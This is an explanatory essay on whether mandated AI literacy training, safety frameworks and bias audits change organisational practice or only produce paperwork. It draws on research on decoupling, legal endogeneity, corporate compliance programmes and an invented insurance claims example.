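# Will mandated AI training and safety policies change practice or only produce paperwork?

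## The duties and the ways an organisation can meet them on paper

Several recent laws on artificial intelligence require organisations to train their staff, write and publish a safety policy, or commission an audit of their software. Legislators expect these measures to lead to better decisions. Sociologists use the term *ceremonial compliance*, or sometimes "symbolic compliance", for cases where an organisation adopts the policies, training or records a law requires without changing its daily work. *Substantive compliance* means changing what people and systems do in the way the law intends.

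The following case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. A home insurer in the European Union employs 400 claims handlers. An AI tool recommends paying, reducing or refusing each claim, and a handler approves or reverses the recommendation. To meet its legal duty on AI training, the insurer writes a policy requiring handlers to check every recommendation against the claim file before they approve it. It also buys a 30-minute online course that ends with a short quiz. 392 handlers finish the course, and the compliance department reports 98% completion to the board. Each handler's daily target is still 100 claims, which leaves under five minutes per claim. When the tool wrongly refuses a valid claim, handlers let the refusal stand about six times in ten, just as they did before the course. The company does not know this because nobody there counts how often handlers approve wrong refusals.

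Experiments make the example of those handlers plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI adviser that was wrong in a quarter of trials, people overrode the wrong advice 44% of the time under one condition and 35% under another. Expertise helps only partly. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The experimenters had simulated the product and planted errors in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures may not hold in a clinic, let alone in a claims department. Still, the two experiments suggest that a half-hour course would have to overcome a strong tendency to accept wrong advice.

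### From legal text to outcome

For a duty of this kind to do any good, it has to pass through five steps. At the insurer they look like this:

1. **Legal text.** European law obliges the insurer to support its staff's understanding of AI.
2. **Internal policy.** The insurer tells handlers to check every recommendation against the file.
3. **Activity.** It runs the course and records who finishes. (Under other laws the activity might be a risk assessment or an audit.)
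4. **Behaviour.** Handlers open the file, compare, and reverse the recommendation when it is wrong.
5. **Outcome.** Fewer policyholders lose money that the insurer owes them.

Policies and activities produce documents almost as a by-product, but behaviour and outcomes leave usable evidence only if somebody sets out to collect it. An organisation's compliance file therefore tends to contain plenty of material on the first three steps and little on the last two.

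In the case as described, activity does not lead to the intended behaviour. The policy requires handlers to check the file and the course repeats the instruction, but handlers with five minutes per claim do not do it. This is *policy–practice decoupling*, in which a written policy exists but people do not carry it out.

In a second version of the case, the insurer halves the daily target, and handlers open every file and complete a checklist confirming that the photographs, the repair invoice and the date of loss are all there. But the tool wrongly applies an exclusion for gradual water damage to burst pipes, and the checklist has no question about exclusions. Everyone follows the policy, and wrong refusals go out at the same rate as before. The gap is now between carrying out the policy and achieving its purpose, which is called *means–ends decoupling*. The sociologists Patricia Bromley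 and Walter Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this second gap is the more prevalent and consequential of the two, and that it often diverts resources from an organisation's core goals. At the insurer it is also the more expensive, since handlers now spend hours on a useless check. It is harder to detect as well, because an inspector who sat beside the handlers for a day would see them following the policy.

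The insurer can also go wrong earlier, when it decides what the law means. It had a duty to support staff's understanding of AI in the context where they use it, but it interpreted this as a duty to provide a generic course, which didn't cover burst pipes.

### Three kinds of duty

The insurer's duty comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act binds *providers*, which develop and supply AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them in their work, as the insurer does. Since the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded the duty in July 2026, both must take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* assigns enforcement to national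 market surveillance authorities, the regulators that each member state appoints. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how an organisation meets the duty. Before the rewording, the Commission's question-and-answer page, *AI Literacy*, told organisations that they needed no certificate and could keep an internal record of their training.

A second kind of duty falls on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest of them to write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, a policy on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders can read the framework and a report on each new model, except what the developer redacts to protect trade secrets or security. Developers confidentially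 send a state emergency office their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI and finds that all of them include a published safety framework.

New York City's Local Law 144 takes a third approach. It requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and post the results online so that outsiders can see them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller judged that enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student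 investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audits.

These laws cover different steps in the chain. The European duty requires only activity. California's law goes one step further, because a developer that does not follow its own framework breaks the law. New York's Local Law 144 requires an audit of something close to an outcome, the rates at which a tool selects people of different races and genders, but does not require employers to act on the results. An employer can post an audit showing a large disparity, keep using the tool, and still comply with Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws continue to apply.

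### Violation, honest failure and ordinary records

If the insurer had written no policy and run no course, it would be openly violating its duty. In ceremonial compliance, by contrast, the company has done the things a regulator can easily check. Whether it has also broken the law depends on the statute. A large developer in California that publishes a framework and then ignores it is liable to a civil penalty, just like one that publishes nothing. A materially misleading statement about its own compliance is a separate breach, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The insurer is in a safer position under European law because it took measures and did not have to guarantee what anyone would learn, though a regulator might object that a generic course ignores the context in which handlers use the tool.

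Even an open violation can be hard to establish from outside. New York's law covers a hiring tool only if its output replaces human judgement or weighs more than any other criterion, and the employer decides whether its own use meets that test. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different legal duties. Of the 373 employers with no posted audit, some may use no such tool, some may have concluded that theirs falls outside the law, and some may have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit has broken the law or never needed one.

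An honest attempt that fails is harder to tell apart from ceremony. Suppose the insurer rebuilt its course around the tool's actual mistakes, cut the daily target and reviewed a sample of decisions every month, and handlers still let half the wrong refusals through. The radiologists' results make that quite plausible. Someone who saw only the error rate could hardly distinguish this insurer from the original one, even though its managers had changed the working conditions and checked the results. The two should diverge over time, because the insurer that checks will find out that its course failed and can try something else, perhaps taking the tool off water-damage claims altogether. Nothing prompts the original insurer to change, since the only figure it collects is already at 98%.

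Intent is a poor way to tell the two apart, since nobody at the original insurer need have planned a sham. Hui Chen advised the US Department of Justice on how to evaluate corporate compliance programmes, and Eugene Soltes studies them at Harvard Business School. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018), they grant that some firms train their employees well, but say they have seen many more "delude themselves" that training is satisfactory because people completed it. This is an impression from practice, not a count, but it fits the insurer, whose compliance department may sincerely believe its own report.

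Records can serve legitimate purposes. The insurer needs to know which eight handlers have not taken the course. Chen and Soltes concede that a signed acknowledgement of the policy may give it legal grounds to dismiss someone who ignores the rules. For staff who barely use an AI system, a note that they attended an awareness session may be all that a law can reasonably require. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the think tank Interface, proposes this for the lowest of its three tiers of staff. Claims handlers belong one tier higher, with people whose jobs require them to use AI. Interface recommends that they know how their particular system fails, how to verify its output and when to escalate. Records become a problem when managers or regulators treat them as proof of ability.

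### What a completion rate measures

The insurer's 98% is the share of all handlers who finished the course. It doesn't measure how they handle claims, and it would be the same whether the course had taught them to catch every error or taught them nothing. The company would learn more from a low rate. If only 40% had finished, it would know that the course could not have worked for most of the staff.

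Completion nevertheless appears to be the most common way for firms to judge whether training is effective, according to a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade publication *Compliance Week* that Chen and Soltes cite. A typical pass mark is a completion rate of 90% or 95%. Chen and Soltes argue that firms mainly want to show regulators that they have done the training.

They also describe the case of Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2012 over the bribery of a government official. Peterson had received seven compliance training sessions and 35 reminders about such conduct. By his account, an employee could announce his name on a training call, put the phone aside and do other work, and the company would record the training as done. Peterson had an obvious motive to blame the programme, and one bribe is little evidence about colleagues whom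 the same sessions may have deterred. The Justice Department did not prosecute the bank, and observers took the decision as an endorsement of its programme. The case shows only that an employee can have a perfect training record and still commit the misconduct the training was meant to prevent.

The insurer would need other measurements to learn whether its course changed anything. To measure what handlers learned, it would have to test them before the course as well as after, because a high score on the final quiz may reflect what they already knew. To measure behaviour, it would have to look at decisions on real claims. Override rates, the obvious statistic, can be misleading. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice altered how often people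 followed it but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. An insurer that reported more overrides after training might only have taught its handlers to distrust the tool, which would harm policyholders whose claims the tool had rightly approved.

The organisation would therefore have to measure separately what share of the tool's wrong recommendations handlers reverse and what share of its right ones they leave alone. To calculate either, experienced people must first rework a sample of files without seeing the tool's answers, to establish which recommendations were wrong. That takes weeks of skilled labour, while exporting a list of course completions takes seconds.

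## How organisations come to separate policy from practice

Cost is one reason the insurer counts course completions but not mistakes. An older explanation, which puts less weight on cost, is that a count of mistakes would embarrass the organisation, and that managers, staff and regulators all have reasons not to ask for one. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan built a theory of organisations around this idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), and much of the later research on ceremonial compliance extends or disputes their argument.

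### Legitimacy, conflict and the avoidance of inspection

Meyer and Rowan questioned the standard theory of their time, which held that organisations had departments, job descriptions and written procedures because these were the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. Researchers who had observed organisations reported that staff often broke the rules, that many decisions never took effect, and that inspections were too vague to coordinate much. If formal structure controlled so little of the work, efficiency could hardly explain why organisations had so much of it.

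Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt certain structures to gain legitimacy. People come to regard some structures, such as a personnel department, a safety officer or certified staff, as the proper way to run an organisation. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted whether or not the structures improve the work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gets money and trust more easily and can defend itself when something goes wrong, while one that omits them looks negligent. In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Similarly, managers whose plans fail can point to the economic analyses their company commissioned as proof of prudence, even if nobody read or believed them.

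The accepted structures then get in the way of the work. General rules have to cover tasks that vary, so a government-mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. Different authorities also promote contradictory rules. At the insurer, the policy of checking every file conflicts with a target of 100 claims a day, and the company has respectable reasons for both.

Meyer and Rowan considered four responses when an organisation's expected structure doesn't fit its work, and thought each only a partial solution. The organisation can refuse the structure, but then it loses the support that the structure brings. It can follow the rules rigidly and let its dealings with the outside world suffer, until staff and customers lose patience. It can admit that its rules don't fit its work, which discredits it. Or it can promise reform, but that means conceding that its present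 arrangements are inadequate.

More often, they argued, organisations keep both the structure and the work but separate them. The policies stay in place while staff do the job as circumstances require. Managers delegate to professionals and don't watch closely. Goals shift from results to categories of activity: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Figures on results are no longer visible. An insurer that knows how many handlers it has trained, but not how many wrong refusals they let through, fits this description closely.

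This arrangement lasts only if nobody inspects it closely. Close inspection would record any mismatch between structure and work, so managers keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ritual. Meyer and Rowan observed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, and that everybody assumes everybody else is acting in good faith. They did not regard this confidence as fraudulent. Staff who believe in the organisation often make an informal effort to keep the work going despite the rules. Meyer and Rowan declined to say whether decoupled organisations were good or bad for society overall.

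On this theory, decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but it is much harder for them to judge a high school graduate in this way. Claims decisions fall in between, because an expert can tell whether a refusal was right, but only by working through the file again.

The 1977 article is weak evidence because it offers propositions and examples but no test. It also does little to explain why one insurer decouples policy from practice when a competitor under the same pressure does not. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review of four decades of research, still lists the causal relationship between copying accepted structures and decoupling among the field's unexamined questions.

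### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not carry out

Testing such a theory requires a policy whose execution can be counted, such as a share buyback plan. In these plans, a company's board approves the purchase of a stated number of the company's own shares, often to return spare cash to shareholders. The plan has no fixed date, and the company may buy all of the shares, a few, or none. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, measured decoupling by how far purchases fell short of the approved number.

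Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 plans to buy back their own shares, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac tracked purchases for five years after each adoption. While a plan was outstanding, a company bought an average of 9% of the shares it could have bought each year. At that pace, more than half would remain unbought after five years.

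Westphal and Zajac suspected that companies with powerful chief executives bought back the least stock, because a buyback hands shareholders cash that the chief executive could otherwise spend. They scored chief executives as powerful if they had served longer than their directors, if most directors had joined after them, if they also chaired the board, and if the directors owned little stock. They also recorded whether a company shared directors with other companies that had not carried out their own buyback plans. They corrected for differences between companies that adopt plans and companies that don't, and controlled for cash flow, debt, size, stock returns and industry, among other things.

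Both factors predicted lower purchases. The links to other companies also mattered more where the chief executive was strong, which suggests that executives learn from colleagues that they can safely let a plan lapse, and do so when it suits them. The habit seemed to carry over between policies. Companies that had announced long-term incentive plans for their executives but granted little or nothing under them later bought back fewer shares.

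The effects are small, however. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation higher, the yearly purchase rate was about 0.4 percentage points lower, on that base of 9%. When the linked companies had bought none of their announced shares rather than all of them, the rate was about 2 points lower. The pattern is detectable across hundreds of companies, but it would do little to help an investor predict what a particular company will do.

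Outside pressure may not make companies carry out their plans. In at least some versions of the model, companies carried out less of their plans when pension funds and other institutions held more of their stock. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors want the formal signs of good governance and find it hard to leave because they have so much money committed.

A company may sincerely plan a buyback and still not carry it out, because a price war or a lawsuit can use up the money. *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a University of Illinois article on research by the finance professor David Ikenberry, reports that some companies announce buybacks they never plan to pursue, but that such cases are rare. Westphal and Zajac had anticipated the objection that unexpected setbacks could explain unexecuted plans. They replied that such setbacks should affect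 companies with weak and strong chief executives alike, and so should not produce the pattern they found. The two positions are compatible, since most boards may announce their plans in earnest and a powerful chief executive may find it easier to let such a plan lapse.

*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), an earlier study by the same pair, helps explain why investors put up with this. It used ten years of data on over 400 corporations and found that shareholders reacted favourably when companies adopted executive incentive plans, even plans they never used. Westphal and Zajac found that 54% of such plans led to no grants. Adopting a plan for show also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced chief executives' control over their boards. A policy that exists only on paper can therefore do harm by satisfying people who would otherwise have demanded a real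 one.

### What closer scrutiny changes

Meyer and Rowan described organisations that outsiders seldom inspected. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that demands for accountability and transparency now push organisations to make their practices match their policies. That pressure should reduce policy–practice decoupling. For example, if a regulator asks the insurer for system logs showing that handlers open each file, the handlers will have to open the files.

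But an inspector can read the logs in an afternoon, while checking the decisions takes weeks of rework, so the inspector checks whether files were opened. When the required activity is the wrong one, like completing a checklist with no question about exclusions, inspection replaces policy–practice decoupling with means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell see this danger in fields where the relationship between means and ends is unclear, and they expect organisations there to grow more complex internally and to remain in "a state of perpetual reform". If nobody can show whether the insurer's checklist works, there is no way to show that the job is finished, and a longer checklist or a new review committee will always look like progress.

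Means–ends decoupling can become more common even as a policy helps more companies. Suppose 20 of 100 insurers carry out their checking policy, and the checks reduce errors at half of those 20. Ten insurers make fewer errors and ten waste their time. If inspections raise the number carrying out the policy to 80 and the success rate holds, 40 insurers make fewer errors and 40 waste their time, four times as many as before in each group. The success rate may not hold, however, because companies may design checks that are easy to show to an inspector but don't necessarily catch mistakes.

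Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes a more pessimistic argument about AI specifically. He proposes that growing regulation can leave organisations with less control over their AI systems. Companies respond to new rules by adding committees, ethics frameworks and compliance roles, and each addition divides authority further. In his example of a lender, technology teams run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability, a data team oversees the datasets, and operational managers apply the results. It is then unclear who may intervene when the system goes wrong. An outside vendor may also own the model and update it in ways the lender cannot fully observe.

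Frimpong presents this as a framework for future research and has no data. Parts of it are plausible. For example, an ethics committee that can advise but not veto gives a company something to show regulators without giving it more control over the system. The causal claim is weaker, because dependence on a vendor would reduce a lender's control even without regulation. To support the hypothesis, someone would have to compare similar companies under heavier and lighter rules and find less control under the heavier ones.

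### Practices that organisations prefer not to write down

Besides falling short of a policy, organisations can also have a practice without a formal policy. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) starts from the observation that outsiders can now see much of what organisations do, which makes it harder for an organisation to say one thing and do another. It may therefore say less to protect its freedom. If it follows a practice without adopting a formal policy, nobody can hold it to a promise when it later wants to change or drop the practice.

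Desai tested the idea on community policing, using data on police agencies across the United States over several years. Agencies that used community policing practices more often were more likely to have a formal policy on them. The link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures, where flexibility should be most valuable. Desai also expected powerful outside groups to push agencies into writing policies as the practices became common, but found no support for that. The results fit the idea that agencies avoid formal policies to stay flexible, but they can't establish that motive, since an agency under conflicting pressures may be unable to agree on a text.

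Some laws hold a company to its own written policies, as California's does with safety frameworks. This gives an AI developer that already runs a demanding test on its models a reason to leave the test out of its framework, or to describe it loosely, in case it later wants to skip the test. An outsider who judged developers by their documents alone would therefore underrate one that does more than it promises.

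### When a policy for show starts to govern the work

Decoupling doesn't always last. A policy that an organisation first adopted for show can later come to govern daily work, which is called *recoupling*. Two well-known case studies show this happening in quite different ways.

András Tilcsik, in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), studied a government agency in a post-Communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal, rule-based procedure for allocating money, but its older managers kept allocating it by personal judgement. To keep up the appearance of following the procedure, the managers recruited people trained to produce the required calculations and documents. These recruits believed in the procedure, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to allocate money as its documents described.

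Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) draws on two years of observation at an American elementary school where teachers had long enjoyed autonomy despite the school's formal commitment to accountability. A new principal took that commitment literally and started to supervise classrooms and enforce the rules. Teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work, and in the turmoil that followed they organised against her.

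Two cases can establish that recoupling happens, but not how often. Recoupling also doesn't guarantee a good result, because an organisation that starts to carry out a bad policy has only moved from policy–practice to means–ends decoupling. Still, Tilcsik's case gives a reason not to dismiss paper compliance. Suppose the insurer hires a specialist in AI errors only to write its policy. She may start asking for samples of refused claims, and if she later runs the claims department, she can get them. If the insurer instead buys the policy from a consultancy, it will have no such specialist on its staff to ask for the samples.

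### How employers' reading of a law can become the law

In all of these cases, the organisation's practice falls short of an outside standard. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations can also change the standard. In this process, which she called *legal endogeneity*, regulated organisations work out their own reading of a vague law, and regulators and courts come to accept that reading as compliance. Her main example was US employment discrimination law.

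The separation of policy from practice begins with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race or sex but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures that they could point to as evidence of compliance. Some of these changed hiring and some did not. Westphal and Zajac cite one of Edelman's early case studies, of a small liberal arts college where an affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while keeping discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

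Personnel managers and employment lawyers then spread the structures from one employer to the next. They had a professional interest in doing so, because companies that fear lawsuits need their services. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced this stage in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). Professional publications promoted grievance procedures as protection against liability when courts had given the idea little support, and the courts later moved towards it.

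Once most respectable employers have such a procedure, judges start to treat it as the mark of a fair employer. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against liability for harassment by supervisors if the harassment had not led to dismissal, demotion or a similar measure. An employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. The obvious evidence is a policy and a complaints procedure. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues coded about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, taking their presence as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked.

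Court opinions cover only disputes that reached a judge, and the far more common settlements may follow other patterns. Judges may sometimes be right to give weight to a grievance procedure, because some procedures do resolve complaints. Under the Supreme Court's test, courts also consider whether the employer took reasonable care, so they can examine whether a procedure works in practice, but Edelman's evidence indicates that they often didn't.

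In ordinary decoupling, a regulator can in principle find that the insurer's course falls short of what the law requires and penalise the shortfall. The regulator can't do this if regulators and courts have come to define the requirement as "a course". The EU's AI literacy duty is open-ended enough for this to happen, and training vendors have much the same interest in defining it as employment lawyers had in defining fair treatment.

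Edelman's account starts with legislators who want to end discrimination and then lose control of what their law means. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question whether researchers should assume that legislators have this aim. If a government mainly wants to be seen acting, a vague law followed by many certificates may satisfy it, and nobody in government will rush to check them.

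### Do vague duties empower the people in charge of compliance?

Researchers who study privacy law have reached nearly opposite conclusions about what happens inside companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. At the time, much of US consumer privacy law rested on a general prohibition of "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforced case by case. On Edelman's account, this is the kind of law under which companies are most likely to create compliance structures that don't change practice.

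The privacy officers said that no checklist could assure a company that it was safe, so senior managers needed somebody who could anticipate what regulators and customers would object to. This gave the officers access to decisions about products and strategy. State laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches also helped, since a breach could now embarrass a company in public. Bamberger and Mulligan later compared five countries in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and found that privacy officers were most influential in the United States and Germany.

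For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, designers and lawyers lower in the hierarchy. He found that privacy hardly figured in design work and that engineers understood it narrowly when it did. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's theory directly, arguing that privacy offices and their vendors turn broad legal duties into policies, assessments and records that substitute for protecting anyone's data.

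Both accounts could accurately describe the same company, since a privacy officer may influence the chief executive without ever having met the engineers. The samples also skew the accounts in opposite directions. Officers with a reputation as leaders are probably more influential than most and have some motive to describe themselves that way, while engineers may not know about a product that the privacy officer stopped before it reached them. Neither set of interviews measured what happened to customers' data. Figures on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are more direct evidence of that.

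The most important factor is probably who can reject the company's reading of its duty. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a case on grounds a company had not foreseen, so vagueness was a risk and an expert who could reduce it was valuable. The judges in Edelman's sample increasingly accepted the compliance structures employers had built. For an employer who expects that treatment, a vague duty is convenient, and the compliance officer's job is to produce the documents. The interviews do not test this explanation, but it accounts for the disagreement without assuming that either side misunderstood the people it interviewed or studied.

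### A model of the choice

A small calculation shows how inspection and punishment affect the choice between real and paper compliance. It is illustrative, and all the figures are invented. Suppose real compliance costs the insurer S a year, for lower daily targets and expert review of sample files, and returns a benefit B in fewer disputes and lawsuits. Paper compliance costs K. A regulator inspects the company in a given year with probability q, an inspection finds the gap between paper and practice with probability d, and the penalty is then F. On average, paper compliance costs K plus the expected penalty, qdF. It is the cheaper choice when

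K + qdF < S − B.

Suppose real compliance costs €400,000 (S) and brings €100,000 in benefits (B), while paperwork alone costs €40,000 (K) and the fine is €1,000,000 (F). Real compliance then has a net cost of €300,000. Paperwork alone costs as much only if the expected penalty, qdF, reaches €260,000, which requires qd to reach 0.26.

If inspectors read only policies and training records, they might find the gap one time in ten, which makes d 0.1. Even a regulator that inspected every company every year would then have only a 0.1 chance of finding a given company's gap that year, below the required 0.26. If inspectors test actual decisions and find the gap eight times in ten, the regulator must inspect 0.26 / 0.8 = 0.325 of companies each year, or about one in three.

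Legislators often turn to larger fines. If 5% of companies are inspected each year, the fine would have to be €52 million when inspectors read documents and €6.5 million when they test decisions. Courts may be reluctant to fine a mid-sized insurer €52 million over a training course.

The company can also do nothing. The table gives the cheapest option at different inspection rates, assuming that any inspection would reveal the missing policy and that the fine is the same.

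| Companies inspected per year | Inspectors read documents (d = 0.1) | Inspectors test decisions (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 10% | Paper compliance | Do nothing |
| 25% | Paper compliance | Paper compliance |
| 50% | Paper compliance | Real compliance |

When inspectors only read documents, raising the inspection rate from 2% to 10% moves companies from open violation to writing policies they don't follow, and inspecting more often changes nothing further. A regulator that counted companies with a policy would report this as a success. When inspectors test decisions, an unfollowed policy protects a company so little that at a 10% inspection rate it saves money by not writing one. Inspections that test decisions therefore do no good until they are fairly frequent, and before that point fewer companies may even have a policy.

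Some earlier findings can be described in the same terms. Legal endogeneity pushes d towards zero, because an inspector who accepts the course as compliance has no gap to find. Reputation can work in either direction. A scandal over wrongly refused claims could cost the insurer far more than the fine, which favours real compliance. But the shareholders Westphal and Zajac studied rewarded plans that existed only on paper. If half of the €100,000 benefit comes from looking responsible, paper compliance also earns that €50,000, and qd has to reach 0.31.

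The model also leaves out professional pride. Claims handlers who dislike refusing valid claims, or a compliance officer like the recruits in Tilcsik's agency, may push for real checks even when the model's arithmetic does not justify them. Companies differ in how many such people they employ and how much power those people have, which is one reason the same law and fine produce different behaviour.

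Lack of skill is the more serious omission, because in the model the insurer already knows how to comply and only has to decide whether to pay for it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) compared 17 multinational companies that faced the same pressures to behave responsibly but differed in whether they carried out their policies. Where outsiders could not see inside the company, managers sometimes separated policy from practice deliberately. Elsewhere, managers faced conflicting demands and disagreed about what these required, and policy and practice drifted apart without anyone choosing it. A higher expected penalty gives managers who do this deliberately a reason to stop. But an insurer that doesn't know which of its tool's refusals are wrong could respond to the same penalty by buying a longer training course.

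## What mandated ethics and conduct training changes

Whether a longer course would help the insurer depends on how training affects the people who take it. Compulsory training in AI use is recent, but large US companies have trained their staff in ethics, harassment law and computer security for decades, often because a court, prosecutor or regulator gave them a reason to. Researchers have studied some of this training closely enough to estimate its effects.

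### A discount on criminal fines

In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, introduced rules for sentencing convicted organisations. A judge starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence, then multiplies it by a lower and an upper figure to get the range for the fine. Both figures depend on a culpability score, which starts at 5 points. The score rises if, for example, senior managers took part in the crime, and falls if the company cooperates. An effective compliance programme lowers it by 3 points.

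Suppose the base fine is $10 million and nothing except the programme affects the score. At 5 points, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the fine is between $10 million and $20 million. The programme lowers the score to 2 points, where the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, so the fine is between $4 million and $8 million, a reduction of 60%.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission made training an explicit requirement in 2004 and extended it to senior managers, according to a history it published, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). Under the Commission's current *Guidelines Manual* (2025), companies should provide "effective training programs" suited to people's roles and periodically evaluate whether their whole compliance programme works. A company that only counts training completions therefore falls short of the guidelines.

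Almost no company has received the discount. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between 1992 and 2021, and Grilli and colleagues found only 11 that got credit for an effective programme. Judges applied the fine rules in only about half of these cases (2,421), partly because the rules exclude most environmental offences, but 11 is still under half a percent of that smaller group. In fiscal year 2025, one organisation out of 36 received the credit, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

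The history also reports that about 90% of the convicted organisations had no compliance programme at all, and suggests that this may have contributed to their prosecution. That inference is weak because some 70% of them had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms are less likely to have a formal programme whether or not they break the law. Federal prosecutors have also considered a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it since 1999, so companies with convincing programmes may never be sentenced. For the same reason, the tiny number of discounts doesn't show that programmes fail.

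The prosecutors' policy probably did more than the discount to spread compliance programmes. A Delaware court added to the pressure in 1996 when it held that directors have a duty to see that their company has adequate systems for reporting wrongdoing, and that any rational director would take the sentencing guidelines into account. A programme could now protect a company, and its directors personally, long before any conviction. By 1998 more than 500 companies had an ethics officer, up from 200 six years earlier, according to a newspaper report that Grilli and colleagues cite.

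They also write that programmes built on the guidelines appear to improve how organisations behave, but they quote only two articles that assert this and no figures. Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* argues that corporate crime and ineffective compliance have persisted despite the incentive.

### Which companies used their programmes

*Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 2013, a reprinted article) reports on a survey sent to 990 of the largest US companies in late 1994, in the guidelines' early years. Of the 254 that replied, 98% dealt with ethics in some formal document. About 90% made employees acknowledge at least once that they had received the policy, but only 45% required this every year. Just over half had put a single officer in charge of ethics, and most of those officers spent no more than a tenth of their time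 on it. Around half the companies never asked an outsider to help evaluate their ethics programme.

Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, a press release on the survey, described most companies with ethics programmes as only "going through the motions". The survey can't support that conclusion, because it measured which policies and offices existed, not whether they worked. A part-time ethics officer, for example, may be enough in a company whose ordinary managers already enforce the rules.

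The same three researchers also asked why some companies build ethics into ordinary management while others keep it separate. In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), they report that outside pressure tended to produce programmes that a company could easily keep separate from its everyday work. Commitment from top managers was associated with both these programmes and integrated ones. At the insurer, a letter from the regulator might be enough to produce a code of conduct and a course, but basing handlers' appraisals on the accuracy of their decisions would probably take an executive who wanted it. A companion article, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), reports that outside factors had more influence on how much a programme covered, while executives' commitment had more influence on how it tried to control behaviour.

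Neither article shows whether companies with a programme break the law less. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers tested this in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), using large companies' violations of US workplace safety law. They found no sign that ethics codes, ethics training or related personnel practices were linked to fewer violations, and suggested that some programmes might be only for show. However, a useful ethics programme could easily have left recorded violations unchanged, because a typical ethics course covers matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest, which have little to do with guard rails or chemical storage. The number of recorded violations also depends on how often inspectors visit.

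### From attendance to outcome

Studies of training are easier to compare if we separate five things they might measure: attendance, knowledge, attitude, behaviour and outcome. The insurer's 98% measures attendance. A test of knowledge would check whether handlers can explain that the tool wrongly applies the water-damage exclusion to burst pipes. Attitude would be whether they think checking its recommendations is worth the effort. Behaviour and outcome mean the same here as in the chain that begins with the legal text.

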